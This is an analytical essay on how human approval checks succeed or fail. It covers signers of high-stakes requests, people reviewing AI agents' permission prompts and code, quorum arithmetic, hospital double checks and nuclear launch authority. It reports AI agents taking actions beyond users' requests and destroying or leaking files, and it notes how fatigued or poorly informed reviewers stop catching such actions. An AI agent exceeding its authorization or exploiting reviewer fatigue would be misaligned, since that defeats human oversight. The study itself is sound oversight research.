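Suppose a signer has a sensitivity of 2, one request in 100 is bad, and a wrong approval is 20 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Then β = 99 × 1/20 = 4.95 and t = 1.80, so she should refuse about 58% of bad requests and 4% of sound ones. If half the requests were bad, β would be 1/20 and t would be −0.50. With the same sensitivity, she should then refuse 99% of bad requests and 69% of sound ones.

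Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are bad, and each wrong refusal carries a penalty of 1 and each wrong approval a penalty of 20. A signer with the best threshold approves 42 bad requests and refuses about 360 sound ones, for a total penalty of about 1,200. If she used the threshold that is best when half the requests are bad, she would approve only one bad request but refuse more than 6,800 sound ones, for a total of nearly 6,900. Approving everything unread would total 2,000, which is worse than careful signing but close enough that a busy official might persuade herself that reading isn't worth the time.

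The next table varies the assumptions, with one bad request in 100 throughout.

| Sensitivity | Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a wrong refusal | Bad requests refused | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 times | 58% | 4% |
| 2 | 200 times | 91% | 26% |
| 3 | 20 times | 83% | 2% |

The second row could describe a signer who handles more dangerous actions, or one whose refusals are less disruptive, for example because a refused request comes back the next day with an explanation instead of being cancelled. Making refusals less disruptive therefore justifies a lower threshold for refusing, even when the harm from a bad approval stays the same. The third row is better still, since the signer catches more bad requests while refusing fewer sound ones. This requires better information or more expertise. Urging her to be vigilant won't achieve it if she was already reading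 carefully.

A sensitivity of 2 is probably a little high. In Yan's experiment, 34 people approved or denied each of an agent's 18 actions separately. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request and allowed 94.1% of the required ones, a sensitivity of about 1.8. The approval screens that Hossain and colleagues tested gave similar values, about 1.3 for the ordinary prompt and 1.8 for the ledger. The ledger's users were better at telling good requests from bad, not just more inclined to refuse.

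Yan's participants missed four in ten of the unauthorized actions, even though these were common, making up 7 of the 18 actions. Some of the misses are debatable. For example, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unauthorized call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help.

There is some direct evidence that rarity changes the threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as they would after lowering their threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) likewise analyses the effect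 across many experiments as a shift in threshold. But searching a picture isn't the same as judging an order. People may also stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing, which would reduce their sensitivity.

Several signers won't necessarily cancel out each other's mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people looking for rare abnormal blood cells, points out that those who see the same low rate of faults can start to err in the same direction.

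The rarity of bad requests doesn't justify approving a purge. If bad requests were 100 times rarer but 100 times more harmful, the level of suspicion at which a signer should withhold approval would barely change. She therefore needs a much lower threshold for suspending 12,000 officials than for resetting a password. But she may learn her threshold from hundreds of password resets and then apply it to the suspension.

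### When AI agents keep asking

The calculation above assumes that the signer reads every request, but many people who use AI agents say they don't. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for permission, and let them choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One respondent had worried about permissions at first but kept seeing similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing.

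These are self-reports, and the researchers suspect that the true decline in care is larger. But people do seem to adjust to the stakes: 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is roughly what the theory recommends, but signers wouldn't take the extra care if a request obscured the stakes, for example by describing a purge as routine account maintenance.

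Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, makes a stronger claim. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes him as saying that people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job, then an okay job, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, misses a real emergency. The pattern is plausible, but he gave no data on how quickly it sets in. Amazon also runs its own agents and would save time if fewer of their actions needed approval.

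Nobody seems to have measured the decline directly. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated it for 125 actions by a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent him every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent him only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though the system allowed some of them without asking. So if reviewers tire in this way, more review can make people less safe. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and knows of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions.

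The best field evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews (11,429 in all), the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews.

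Yu and colleagues tested, as far as they could, whether approval rose because the agents got better. The agents' submissions didn't become smaller. Approval rose more with a reviewer's own experience than with the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the researchers take as a sign of less inspection.

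The comments are weaker evidence than they look, though, because better code would also produce more approvals and give reviewers fewer faults to comment on. Reviews also came later, a median of 13.5 hours after submission instead of 3.9, but that probably reflects a longer queue and is little indication of how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality and concede that they can't rule out that reviewers were right to become more trusting.

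In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files, or that had a flaw that could let this happen. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched off the approval prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt told the user too little. One prompt asked to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permitted whatever code the script contained.

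These are reports of trouble, so they can't show how often review fails or how much harm review prevents. They suggest that people abandon review more often than they are deceived by an individual prompt. A signer in a quorum usually can't switch the prompts off, but she can approve each one without reading it.

Fatigue and poor information also make each other worse. Someone who can't tell from the prompt what a command will do gains nothing by reading it and has little reason to read the next one. Adding detail helps only up to a point. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of practitioners said they sometimes skipped an agent's account of its reasoning because they lacked time, were tired or had too much of it to read.

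### What a high approval rate means

A high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping unless we also know how many requests deserved approval. If 99% of requests are sound, a signer who never makes a mistake approves 99% of them. People often cite high approval rates as proof anyway. Salerno and colleagues, for instance, mention a published figure of 93% for the coding agent Claude Code in connection with approval fatigue.

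The table compares four signers who each receive one bad request in 100.

| Signer | Requests approved | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 99% | 100% |
| Refuses one request in 100 at random | 99% | 1% |
| Has a sensitivity of 2 and the best threshold | 96% | 58% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |

The first two signers have identical approval rates, although one is perfect and the other doesn't read the requests. The careful but fallible signer has a lower approval rate than the perfect one because she refuses some sound requests. A ministry that rewarded low approval rates could end up with signers who refuse at random. Only the catch rate, the share of bad requests that a signer refuses, distinguishes these signers. It should be reported with the false refusal rate, the share of sound requests refused, because a signer who refused everything would also catch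 every bad request.

Some permission systems learn from a user's past decisions and then approve similar requests automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A system that learned from a tired signer would keep repeating her poor decisions after she had rested.

A signer's catch rate is hard to measure because bad requests are rare. If one request in 100 is bad, a signer who handles 200 a year will see about two bad ones, far too few to distinguish a good signer from a careless one. Her colleagues may also never learn which two they were. In the file-damage cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 10% of users discovered it only later and 8% remained unaware. To learn a signer's catch rate within a reasonable time, an organization would have to insert bad requests of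 its own and see whether she refuses them.

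## Do more signers catch more bad requests?

A signer who catches 70% of bad requests lets through 30 of every 100. A second signer of equal skill should refuse 21 of those 30, and a third should refuse about six of the remaining nine. This is the basic case for a quorum. It assumes that the signers err independently, so the requests one signer misses are no harder for the next than any others.

### Quorum arithmetic

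If each signer misses a bad request with probability m, and k signers who err independently must all approve, a bad request passes with probability m^k. With m = 0.3, one signer catches 70% of bad requests, two catch 91% and three catch 97.3%. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses the same figures to show what a second or third inspector could add in theory, but warns that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent.

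A 3-of-5 quorum does much worse than three signers who must all agree. Suppose that refusals stay private and the requester can still ask the other signers. A bad request then passes if any three of the five miss it, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 16.3%.

Three signers who must all agree would let through 2.7% of bad requests. Adding people to the pool while still requiring three signatures lets more through. Under a 3-of-7 rule, 35% of bad requests pass, which is more than a single signer would let through. The larger pool gives the requester more people to try, and gives a leader who wants three accomplices more people to choose from.

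The remedy is to let refusals block a request, as in the rule described earlier, where two are enough. The table assumes that each signer also refuses 7% of sound requests, the rate for a signer with a sensitivity of 2 who catches 70% of bad ones.

| Rule | Bad requests that pass | Sound requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 30% | 7% |
| Two signers, both must approve | 9% | 13.5% |
| Three signers, all must approve | 2.7% | 19.6% |
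| Three of five, refusals stay private | 16.3% | 0.3% |
| Three of five, two refusals block | 3.1% | 4.2% |

A quorum of five signers in which two refusals block a request does better than a single signer on both counts, but it takes five people's time. The software also has to wait for all five answers. If it released the order at the third approval, 8.4% of bad requests would pass, because some signers would never get the chance to object.

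In these figures, a refusal counts only as a vote, but it can also alert the other signers to something they may have missed. If one signer refuses because the list includes most of the electoral commission, the other four only have to decide whether that matters, without having to notice it themselves. So every signer should see any refusal, and the reason for it, before the software executes anything.

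### Mistakes that all the signers make

Suppose that a common cause, such as the altered web page at Bybit, affects a share c of bad requests and that every signer approves those. If the signers judge the rest independently, the chance that a bad request passes is

c + (1 − c)m^k.

With c = 0.2 and m = 0.3, three signers (k = 3) would let through 22% of bad requests. Two would let through 27% and five would let through 20.2%, and adding more signers can't bring the figure below 20%. Reducing c is more effective. If the organization halved it to 0.1, two signers would let through only 18%. It might do this by giving one signer the staff directory and the other the login records, so they no longer depend on a single briefing.

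Signers can also miss the same requests without sharing a briefing, because some bad requests are harder to recognize than others. Suppose each signer misses 5% of the obvious ones and 55% of the subtle ones, and the two types are equally common. The average miss rate is still 30%, but three signers who must all agree let through 8.3%, instead of the 2.7% they would let through if all bad requests were equally hard to recognize. Nearly all the bad requests that pass are subtle, and a requester who wants to deceive the signers will try to make every request subtle.

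### Leaving the checking to someone else

A signer may also skip the check because she expects a colleague to do it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. The whole group gets a benefit if at least one person volunteers, and loses it if nobody does. Volunteering is a burden, so each person would prefer that somebody else did it.

Let K be the cost to a signer of checking a request carefully, and U her loss if a bad request goes through. Assume that one careful check is enough to stop it. A signer who checks always pays K. A signer who doesn't check loses U, but only if none of the other N − 1 signers check either. If every signer skips the check with probability q, checking and skipping are equally attractive when K = U × q^(N−1). This gives the formula in Diekmann (1993):

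q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)).

If each of N signers skips the check with probability q, the chance that nobody checks is q^N. Suppose each signer finds the effort of checking a tenth as bad as the loss. A lone signer would always check. With two signers, each skips the check 10% of the time, and the chance that neither checks is 1%. With five signers, each skips it 56% of the time, and the chance that nobody checks is 5.6%. As the group grows further, this chance approaches 10%.

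Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, larger groups were more likely to have at least one volunteer. People also differed considerably in how willing they were to volunteer, so a larger group may be more likely to include somebody conscientious.

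That supports having more signers only if one conscientious person can stop the request. Under a 3-of-5 rule with private refusals, the other four can outvote her. The game also assumes that a bad approval hurts the signers, but an official who signs a purge may lose very little. If each of five such officials finds careful checking half as burdensome as the loss she would suffer from a bad approval, the chance that none of them checks is 42%.

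### Pairs in the laboratory

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because others share it. Skitka cites an experiment in which people had to notice brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

Skitka's second experiment tested whether a partner protects people from automation bias. In it, 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone used the flight simulator and the unreliable aid described earlier. In each pair, the "pilot" followed the target and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the instruments but also had to solve multiplication problems.

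Adding a second person didn't reduce the number of events missed or the number of wrong instructions followed. Showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either, nor did telling participants that they must check every instruction. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes was the only measure that helped. Participants with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the ordinary training. But it didn't help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

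The pairs shared one display and one set of buttons, and the co-pilot had arithmetic to do. They were more like two officials looking at a request together while one answers email than two signers who each have to reach a decision.

Cymek studied pairs of people who worked one after the other. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. In the first experiment, partners couldn't see each other's results (a "blinded" check). Together they found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. Partners spent about as long on each image as people working alone, so there was no sign of social loafing. The first partner found about 50% of the targets and the second about 46%, so the pairs came close to the 73% that two fully independent people with those rates would have found between them.

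In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the first inspector had become tired or distracted. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which isn't clearly different from either. The gap between first and second inspectors may therefore be partly because first inspectors worked harder when they knew a colleague would see their marks.

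When second inspectors no longer saw the earlier marks, they found 34% of the targets, almost the same as people working alone (36%), and the pairs together found 67%. So pairs did much better than individuals in both experiments, and showing the second inspector the earlier marks made little difference to the pair's combined result.

The second inspectors also raised an average of only 0.4 false alarms over the whole experiment, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. That saves trouble if the earlier inspector was right. But it may also mean that people hesitate to object to something a colleague has passed, which would be dangerous in a quorum.

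Pairs also spent about twice as long on each image in total. Cymek didn't test one person searching for twice as long, so part of the pairs' advantage may come from the extra time rather than the second person.

Loafing can be worse when people have other work to do. Cymek describes an earlier study in which two people monitored an automated chemical plant at the same time. Each checked so much less than a person working alone that the pair did not check significantly more of the system's decisions than one person did. This fits Skitka's result, and busy officials probably work in conditions closer to these than to those of a quiet laboratory with one task.

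### What hospitals have learned from double checks

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 86% agreed that double checks can catch one person's errors, but 45% said two people sometimes make the same mistake, and 28% said the double check was often a superficial routine. While 30% thought some colleagues relied too much on the second person, only 15% said they sometimes did so themselves.

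Researchers have had difficulty showing that double checks prevent errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that they work better than single checks. One possible reason is that few of the checks are independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study that observed more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of them. Nurses did one in only 1% of these cases, and in 93% they shared information while checking. The required double checks had no measurable effect on errors. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, perhaps because they asked for a second opinion when they were unsure.

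Two people can also check a step and both miss the error in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and hadn't noticed the error. In another simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff carried out a median of only one of the seven items in the double check.

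*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which paired nurses had to check independently. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave simulated doses, some of which contained planted errors. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If the two nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have caught 89%, so the second check produced only about half of the expected improvement.

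The formula for common causes reproduces both results if c is 0.20 and m is 0.17. A third nurse would then raise the catch rate by only about two percentage points. These values are illustrative, not measured, because social loafing could also explain the shortfall. The trial did find loafing, especially among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. Double-checking brought no benefit for these nurses. Pairs caught 67.0% of errors, compared with 73.0% for single checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Among more experienced nurses, the catch rate rose from 63.2% with single checks to 82.5% with double-checking.

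Westbrook, who led the research, concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to a US children's intensive care unit that removed the requirement and had no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children. She also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs. But that figure is for each nurse individually, and a pair still caught more errors than a single nurse.

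Her conclusion rests partly on the staff time that second checks take, which is a very different consideration for a quorum. In one hospital, second checks took up about 300 nursing hours a day. In the trial, an independent double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check. That would be a trivial amount of time to spend getting a second opinion on suspending 12,000 officials.

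Other evidence is more favourable to double checks. ECRI's *Independent double checks* supports using them selectively and lists several studies, including a simulation in which the second nurse had to notice that a drug was meant for a different patient. Nurses noticed 15% of the time with an ordinary checklist and 80% of the time with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Skitka's prompt had no effect, perhaps because it said only "Verify", without naming anything to look for. A signer may likewise do better with a question such as "how many of these people work for the electoral commission?" than with a general reminder to be careful.

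Checks that aren't independent can also help. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* describes a randomized trial in which pairs of emergency doctors routinely cross-checked each other's decisions. Adverse events became significantly less common, mostly because near misses fell. According to ACEP Now's *Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*, emergency doctors usually decide alone, quickly and with incomplete information. A conversation may therefore bring up something one of them hadn't considered. This suggests that signers should each reach a judgement alone, then discuss it with the others before the decision becomes final.

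Hospitals may soon have better evidence from a five-year British research programme, begun in January 2025, that will test whether nurses can safely do fewer double checks (Halligan, 2025).

### After a senior colleague has signed

A second signature may add little if the first signer is senior to the second. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. New graduates were also less likely to double-check when senior nurses didn't. Most of this evidence comes from interviews and focus groups, which show that deference exists but don't measure how many errors go uncaught because of it.

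Experiments suggest that people respond more to a colleague's record than to a reputation. Cymek describes a study in which people checked a document that somebody else had already reviewed. They spent less time on it and missed more errors if the earlier reviewer had been highly reliable, but not if the reviewer had been less reliable. In another study, researchers told some inspectors that the previous inspector was highly experienced, which made no difference to how many faults they found. But the previous inspector had found only 66% of the faults, so they could see that he wasn't very reliable. An official who has watched a minister approve 200 requests without trouble has seen nothing to suggest that the minister is unreliable.

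Some deference to an earlier signer is reasonable. Take the careful signer from the earlier calculation, who had a sensitivity of 2, saw one bad request in 100 and refused 58% of the bad ones. Among the requests she approves, only about one in 228 is bad. A second signer who knows this should require stronger evidence to refuse, and by the same formula her best threshold rises from 1.80 to 2.21. She will refuse only 42% of the bad requests that reach her. Together, the two signers still catch about 75% of all bad requests, more than either would alone.

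Suppose the first signer approves everything without reading it, perhaps because he expects the second to check. The second signer still trusts his approval and uses the higher threshold. The pair then catches 42% of bad requests, fewer than the 58% that one careful signer would catch alone, even though the second signer reads every request and responds sensibly to what she believes about her colleague.

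The calculation leaves out fear. A junior official may recognize a bad order and sign it anyway because the minister, who has already signed, decides whether she is promoted. The software could hide each signer's decision until everyone has answered, or the most junior signer could go first. In Cymek's experiments, hiding the first inspector's marks made little difference to what pairs found, but the two inspectors were strangers of equal rank, so neither had reason to fear the other. Hiding decisions won't help if the minister tells his colleagues what he wants.

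### When another signer is worth having

A second signer is worth the time for a rare order that would be hard to undo. Pairs did better than individuals in both of Cymek's experiments and in the nurses' trial, even though some members made less effort than they would have alone. A third or fourth signer adds much less unless she has something the others lack, such as direct access to the staff directory, knowledge of election law, or an employer outside the ministry whom the official giving the order can't overrule.

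For routine requests, the extra reading can cancel out the benefit of adding a signer. If two signers each miss 30% of bad requests, 9% get past both. If the organization then requires a third signature on everything, and the heavier workload raises each signer's miss rate to 50%, 12.5% get past all three. The third signer stops helping once the miss rate reaches about 45%. An organization with five trained signers and a long queue could therefore assign two to each routine request and ask all five only about the most important ones.

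## Does confirming that an order is authentic show that it is lawful?

Signers can all carefully confirm that an order is authentic without checking whether it is lawful. An order is authentic if it comes, unaltered, from the person entitled to give it. It is lawful if that person has the legal power to give it and the law permits what it requires. A secret code or cryptographic signature can confirm authenticity in seconds, but somebody has to judge lawfulness by weighing facts and arguments. In the procedure for launching US nuclear weapons, many people check authenticity, but very few are in a position to judge lawfulness.

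### From the president to the launch crews

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that he doesn't need the agreement of Congress or his military leaders, and that neither can overrule him. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, follows an order from the White House to the missiles. So does *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018), written by a former launch officer. The table combines the two accounts.

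| Stage | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Planners prepare attack options | Military lawyers | Whether each option would comply with the law of armed conflict |
| The president decides | Any advisers who have joined the call | Whatever they choose to raise, though he can ignore them |
| The president gives the order | A command centre, usually at the Pentagon | Whether he has read out the right code from his identity card |
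| The crews receive the order | The officers of each crew | Whether a code in the message matches one in their safe |
| The crews launch | The same officers | Whether a colleague agrees that the message is valid |

Lawyers review the planned options before anyone knows the facts of a real crisis. If planners draw up a new option during a crisis, lawyers review that too, but in a hurry. Nobody in the later stages has to confirm that the order is legal. Even the defence secretary only gives advice if the president asks for it.

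The message to the crews is about 150 characters long. It specifies the attack plan and the launch time, and includes codes to unlock the weapons and to authenticate the order, but it gives no reasons. A matching code doesn't strictly prove that the president gave the order. The command centres hold all the codes in the message, so the crews have to assume that someone there checked the president's identity. Land-based missiles can launch within two minutes of the order's arrival, and nobody can recall them.

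### Whom the two-person rule binds

The two-person rule applies to people who handle and launch nuclear weapons, not to the president. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) describes the rule's purpose as preventing a lone individual from performing "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". At least two authorized people must be present, and each must be able to detect such an act promptly. A crew could follow every procedure correctly and still carry out an unlawful order, a limitation the rule shares with NIST's definition of dual authorization.

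Almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some version of the rule, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Many also give a defence minister or the head of the general staff an important role in authorizing a launch, but the United States does not.

Launching the land-based missiles also requires a quorum. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews can launch all 50 by turning their keys. Knight-Boyle points out that the other six officers could refuse without stopping the launch. The quorum protects against a single rogue crew but offers little protection against a bad order from above. If each crew independently refused an unlawful order 70% of the time, at least two crews would still comply 47% of the time.

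### Major Hering's question

In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, was training to become a launch officer. After a class, he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", as reported in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane*. The instructor asked him to put the question in writing.

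Hering told Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017) that he was very satisfied with the checks on the crews but worried that the course had covered no checks on the person who gives the order. He wrote in his letter that he might someday have to launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order", and that he would turn his key, but with a conflict of conscience. The Air Force removed him from training about six days before graduation and told him he had no need to know. He replied that he did, "because I am a human being", according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). He lost his promotion and his security clearance, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the Air Force.

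The general in charge of the missile force was less sympathetic and said Hering attached a condition whenever he promised to turn his key, such as that he thought the order legal or the launch morally necessary. Hering told Radiolab that this was false and that he had only wanted assurance that some check on the president existed. An officer who insists on judging every order himself could block a valid one, but one who only asks whether anyone has judged the order could do the job as well as any other if the Air Force had a good answer.

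### The duty to refuse and the price of being wrong

US military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but it favours obedience in doubtful cases. *What You Should Know About Trump's Legal Authority* (Weirick and Bracknell, 2018), written by two retired Marine lawyers, quotes the Manual for Courts-Martial, under which a subordinate may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. Disobeying such an order is "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Weirick and Bracknell give the example of a deliberate, unprovoked attack on a purely civilian target with no military necessity.

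An officer who refuses a lawful order can receive a dishonourable discharge and up to five years in prison in peacetime, and the death penalty in wartime. Robert Eatinger, a former CIA lawyer, explains in The Cipher Brief that sincerely believing the order was unlawful generally doesn't help the officer if a court later disagrees. If the officer obeys, the inference that the order was lawful protects him unless the order was patently illegal or he knew it was unlawful. When the law is unclear, obeying is therefore safer for the officer.

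Eatinger describes a case in which the law is very unclear. The president orders a nuclear strike on a hostile state that has a few nuclear weapons and is testing missiles, but has not attacked and shows no sign of preparing to. Congress has not authorized a war. The order appears to violate part of the War Powers Resolution of 1973, but the executive branch has long considered that part too narrow to be constitutional, and the courts have not settled the question. Eatinger thinks it unlikely that any officer would refuse the order on these grounds.

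### Who could judge the order

The crews would find it hard to recognize even a patently illegal order. At a 2019 seminar held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US security organization, the legal researcher Ashley Nicolas said that operators verify only that an order comes from the president. According to Miller's *NTI Seminar*, they are unlikely to have the time, information, qualifications or authority to judge its legality. Knight-Boyle agrees that crews in underground bunkers would have no basis for a decision. A strike might be lawful in response to incoming missiles and unlawful if there were no attack, but the crews would receive the same message in both cases.

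The job of checking that an order is lawful falls to a handful of senior officers. In *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler*, Kehler (2017) told a Senate committee that when he led Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, he and other senior leaders had to resolve legal problems on the crews' behalf. He said the crews "must have complete confidence" that someone has enforced the highest legal standards.

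It is unclear what would happen if one of these leaders objected. Kehler said he would have replied, "I'm not ready to proceed", but that he didn't know what would happen next, according to The Hill's *Retired general says officers can refuse nuclear strike order, but process murky* (2017). The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a modified order more often than to a refusal. Weirick and Bracknell think a general shouldn't raise the issue unless the order is manifestly unlawful.

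Blair writes that the Pentagon normally sends the order directly to the crews and that Strategic Command receives it at the same time. Its commander could try to cancel the launch, but would almost certainly be too late. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that if the president called without warning in peacetime, the command centre would probably ask questions and bring in advisers before sending anything. That seems plausible, since nothing would force the officers to hurry. Knight-Boyle worries more about an erratic president during a war, when a nuclear strike is easier to justify legally.

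### Obedience or judgement

Deterrence is one reason to want crews that don't judge their orders. If an enemy thinks the crews might hesitate, it has less reason to fear retaliation and may be more willing to attack. *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (Feaver, 2017) describes an "always/never dilemma": the weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and never otherwise. Crews who judged for themselves would also judge badly because they lack the facts, and might refuse a lawful response to a real attack. If officers can block any order they consider wrong, the military also has a veto over the elected president. *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) argues that this would badly damage civilian control, even though refusing to launch may look like the safer mistake.

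The case against relying on authentication is that it lets through every order from the right person, even if he is drunk, deluded or committing a crime. The need for speed is also a much weaker reason to rely on it when the president wants to strike first and no attack is on its way. And nobody may end up judging whether the order is lawful, because the crews trust that their commanders have done so, while the commanders presume that it is lawful because it came from the president.

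Defenders of the current system reply that officers wouldn't behave like this. Kehler told the senators that the military "does not blindly follow orders", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Kurtz's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* (2024) also argues that people can count on the military's integrity. There are also informal safeguards, such as the expectation that submarine captains will make contact if an unexpected launch order seems out of character, as War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* notes.

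Informal safeguards can depend on who holds office. In 1974, Defence Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to check any nuclear order with him or the secretary of state. Knight-Boyle points out that the officials had no obligation to check.

The arguments for obedience make a convincing case that crews shouldn't judge lawfulness themselves. But crews could still require evidence that someone better informed has judged it, which is close to what Hering says he wanted. The launch message contains no such evidence, so crews have to take the legal review on trust.

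### Proposals to add a legal check

Betts and Waxman propose requiring two certificates before the United States uses nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it is legal. An officer who received an order without these certificates would have a firm legal basis for refusing it. The requirement wouldn't apply during an enemy attack.

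In *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Jonas and McWhorter (2023) compare this with other proposals and prefer one of their own, which requires both the vice president and the defence secretary to agree to a first strike. The table also includes a 2025 bill that Knight-Boyle describes.

| Who must approve or certify | What they decide | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Defence secretary and attorney general | The secretary decides whether the order is genuine, the attorney general whether it is legal | The attorney general isn't involved enough in military matters (Jonas and McWhorter) |
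| Defence secretary (2025 bill) | Whether the order is both genuine and legal | An unelected official could in practice veto the president's decision (Knight-Boyle) |
| Vice president and Speaker of the House | Whether the order is both genuine and legal | Party conflict could cause deadlock or leaks (Jonas and McWhorter) |
| Vice president and defence secretary | Whether to use nuclear weapons first | Neither has to certify legality as a separate question |
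| Congress | Whether to declare war and authorize nuclear use | The president could still make a terrible decision alone later in the war (Blair) |

Jonas and McWhorter argue against involving Supreme Court justices, who are used to taking months, rather than minutes, to decide. They also consider mandatory consultation too weak, because the president could ignore the advice.

Betts and Waxman's proposal separates authenticity from lawfulness more clearly than the others. But the attorney general couldn't judge lawfulness from legal texts alone. Blair explains in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate* that she would have to certify that the strike was proportionate and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would suffice. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon official, told Knight-Boyle that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if it saved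 170 million Americans, but that someone would have to demonstrate this to the lawyer. If the attorney general couldn't test that estimate, she would be relying on whoever produced it. Blair warns that her certificate could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers examine the issues much more deeply and set firm guidelines in advance.

### Three certificates for the 12,000 officials

If the senior official signs the suspension order with his own key and the AI system confirms that the signature is valid, that is good evidence that he gave the order. It doesn't show that any law allows him to suspend 12,000 people. The signers know as little about the law as a launch crew does, but unlike the crew, they have time to ask. The ministry could therefore reverse the military presumption that orders are lawful, so that a request fails unless someone shows that it has a legal basis.

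It could also divide the work among people who are each qualified to answer one question.

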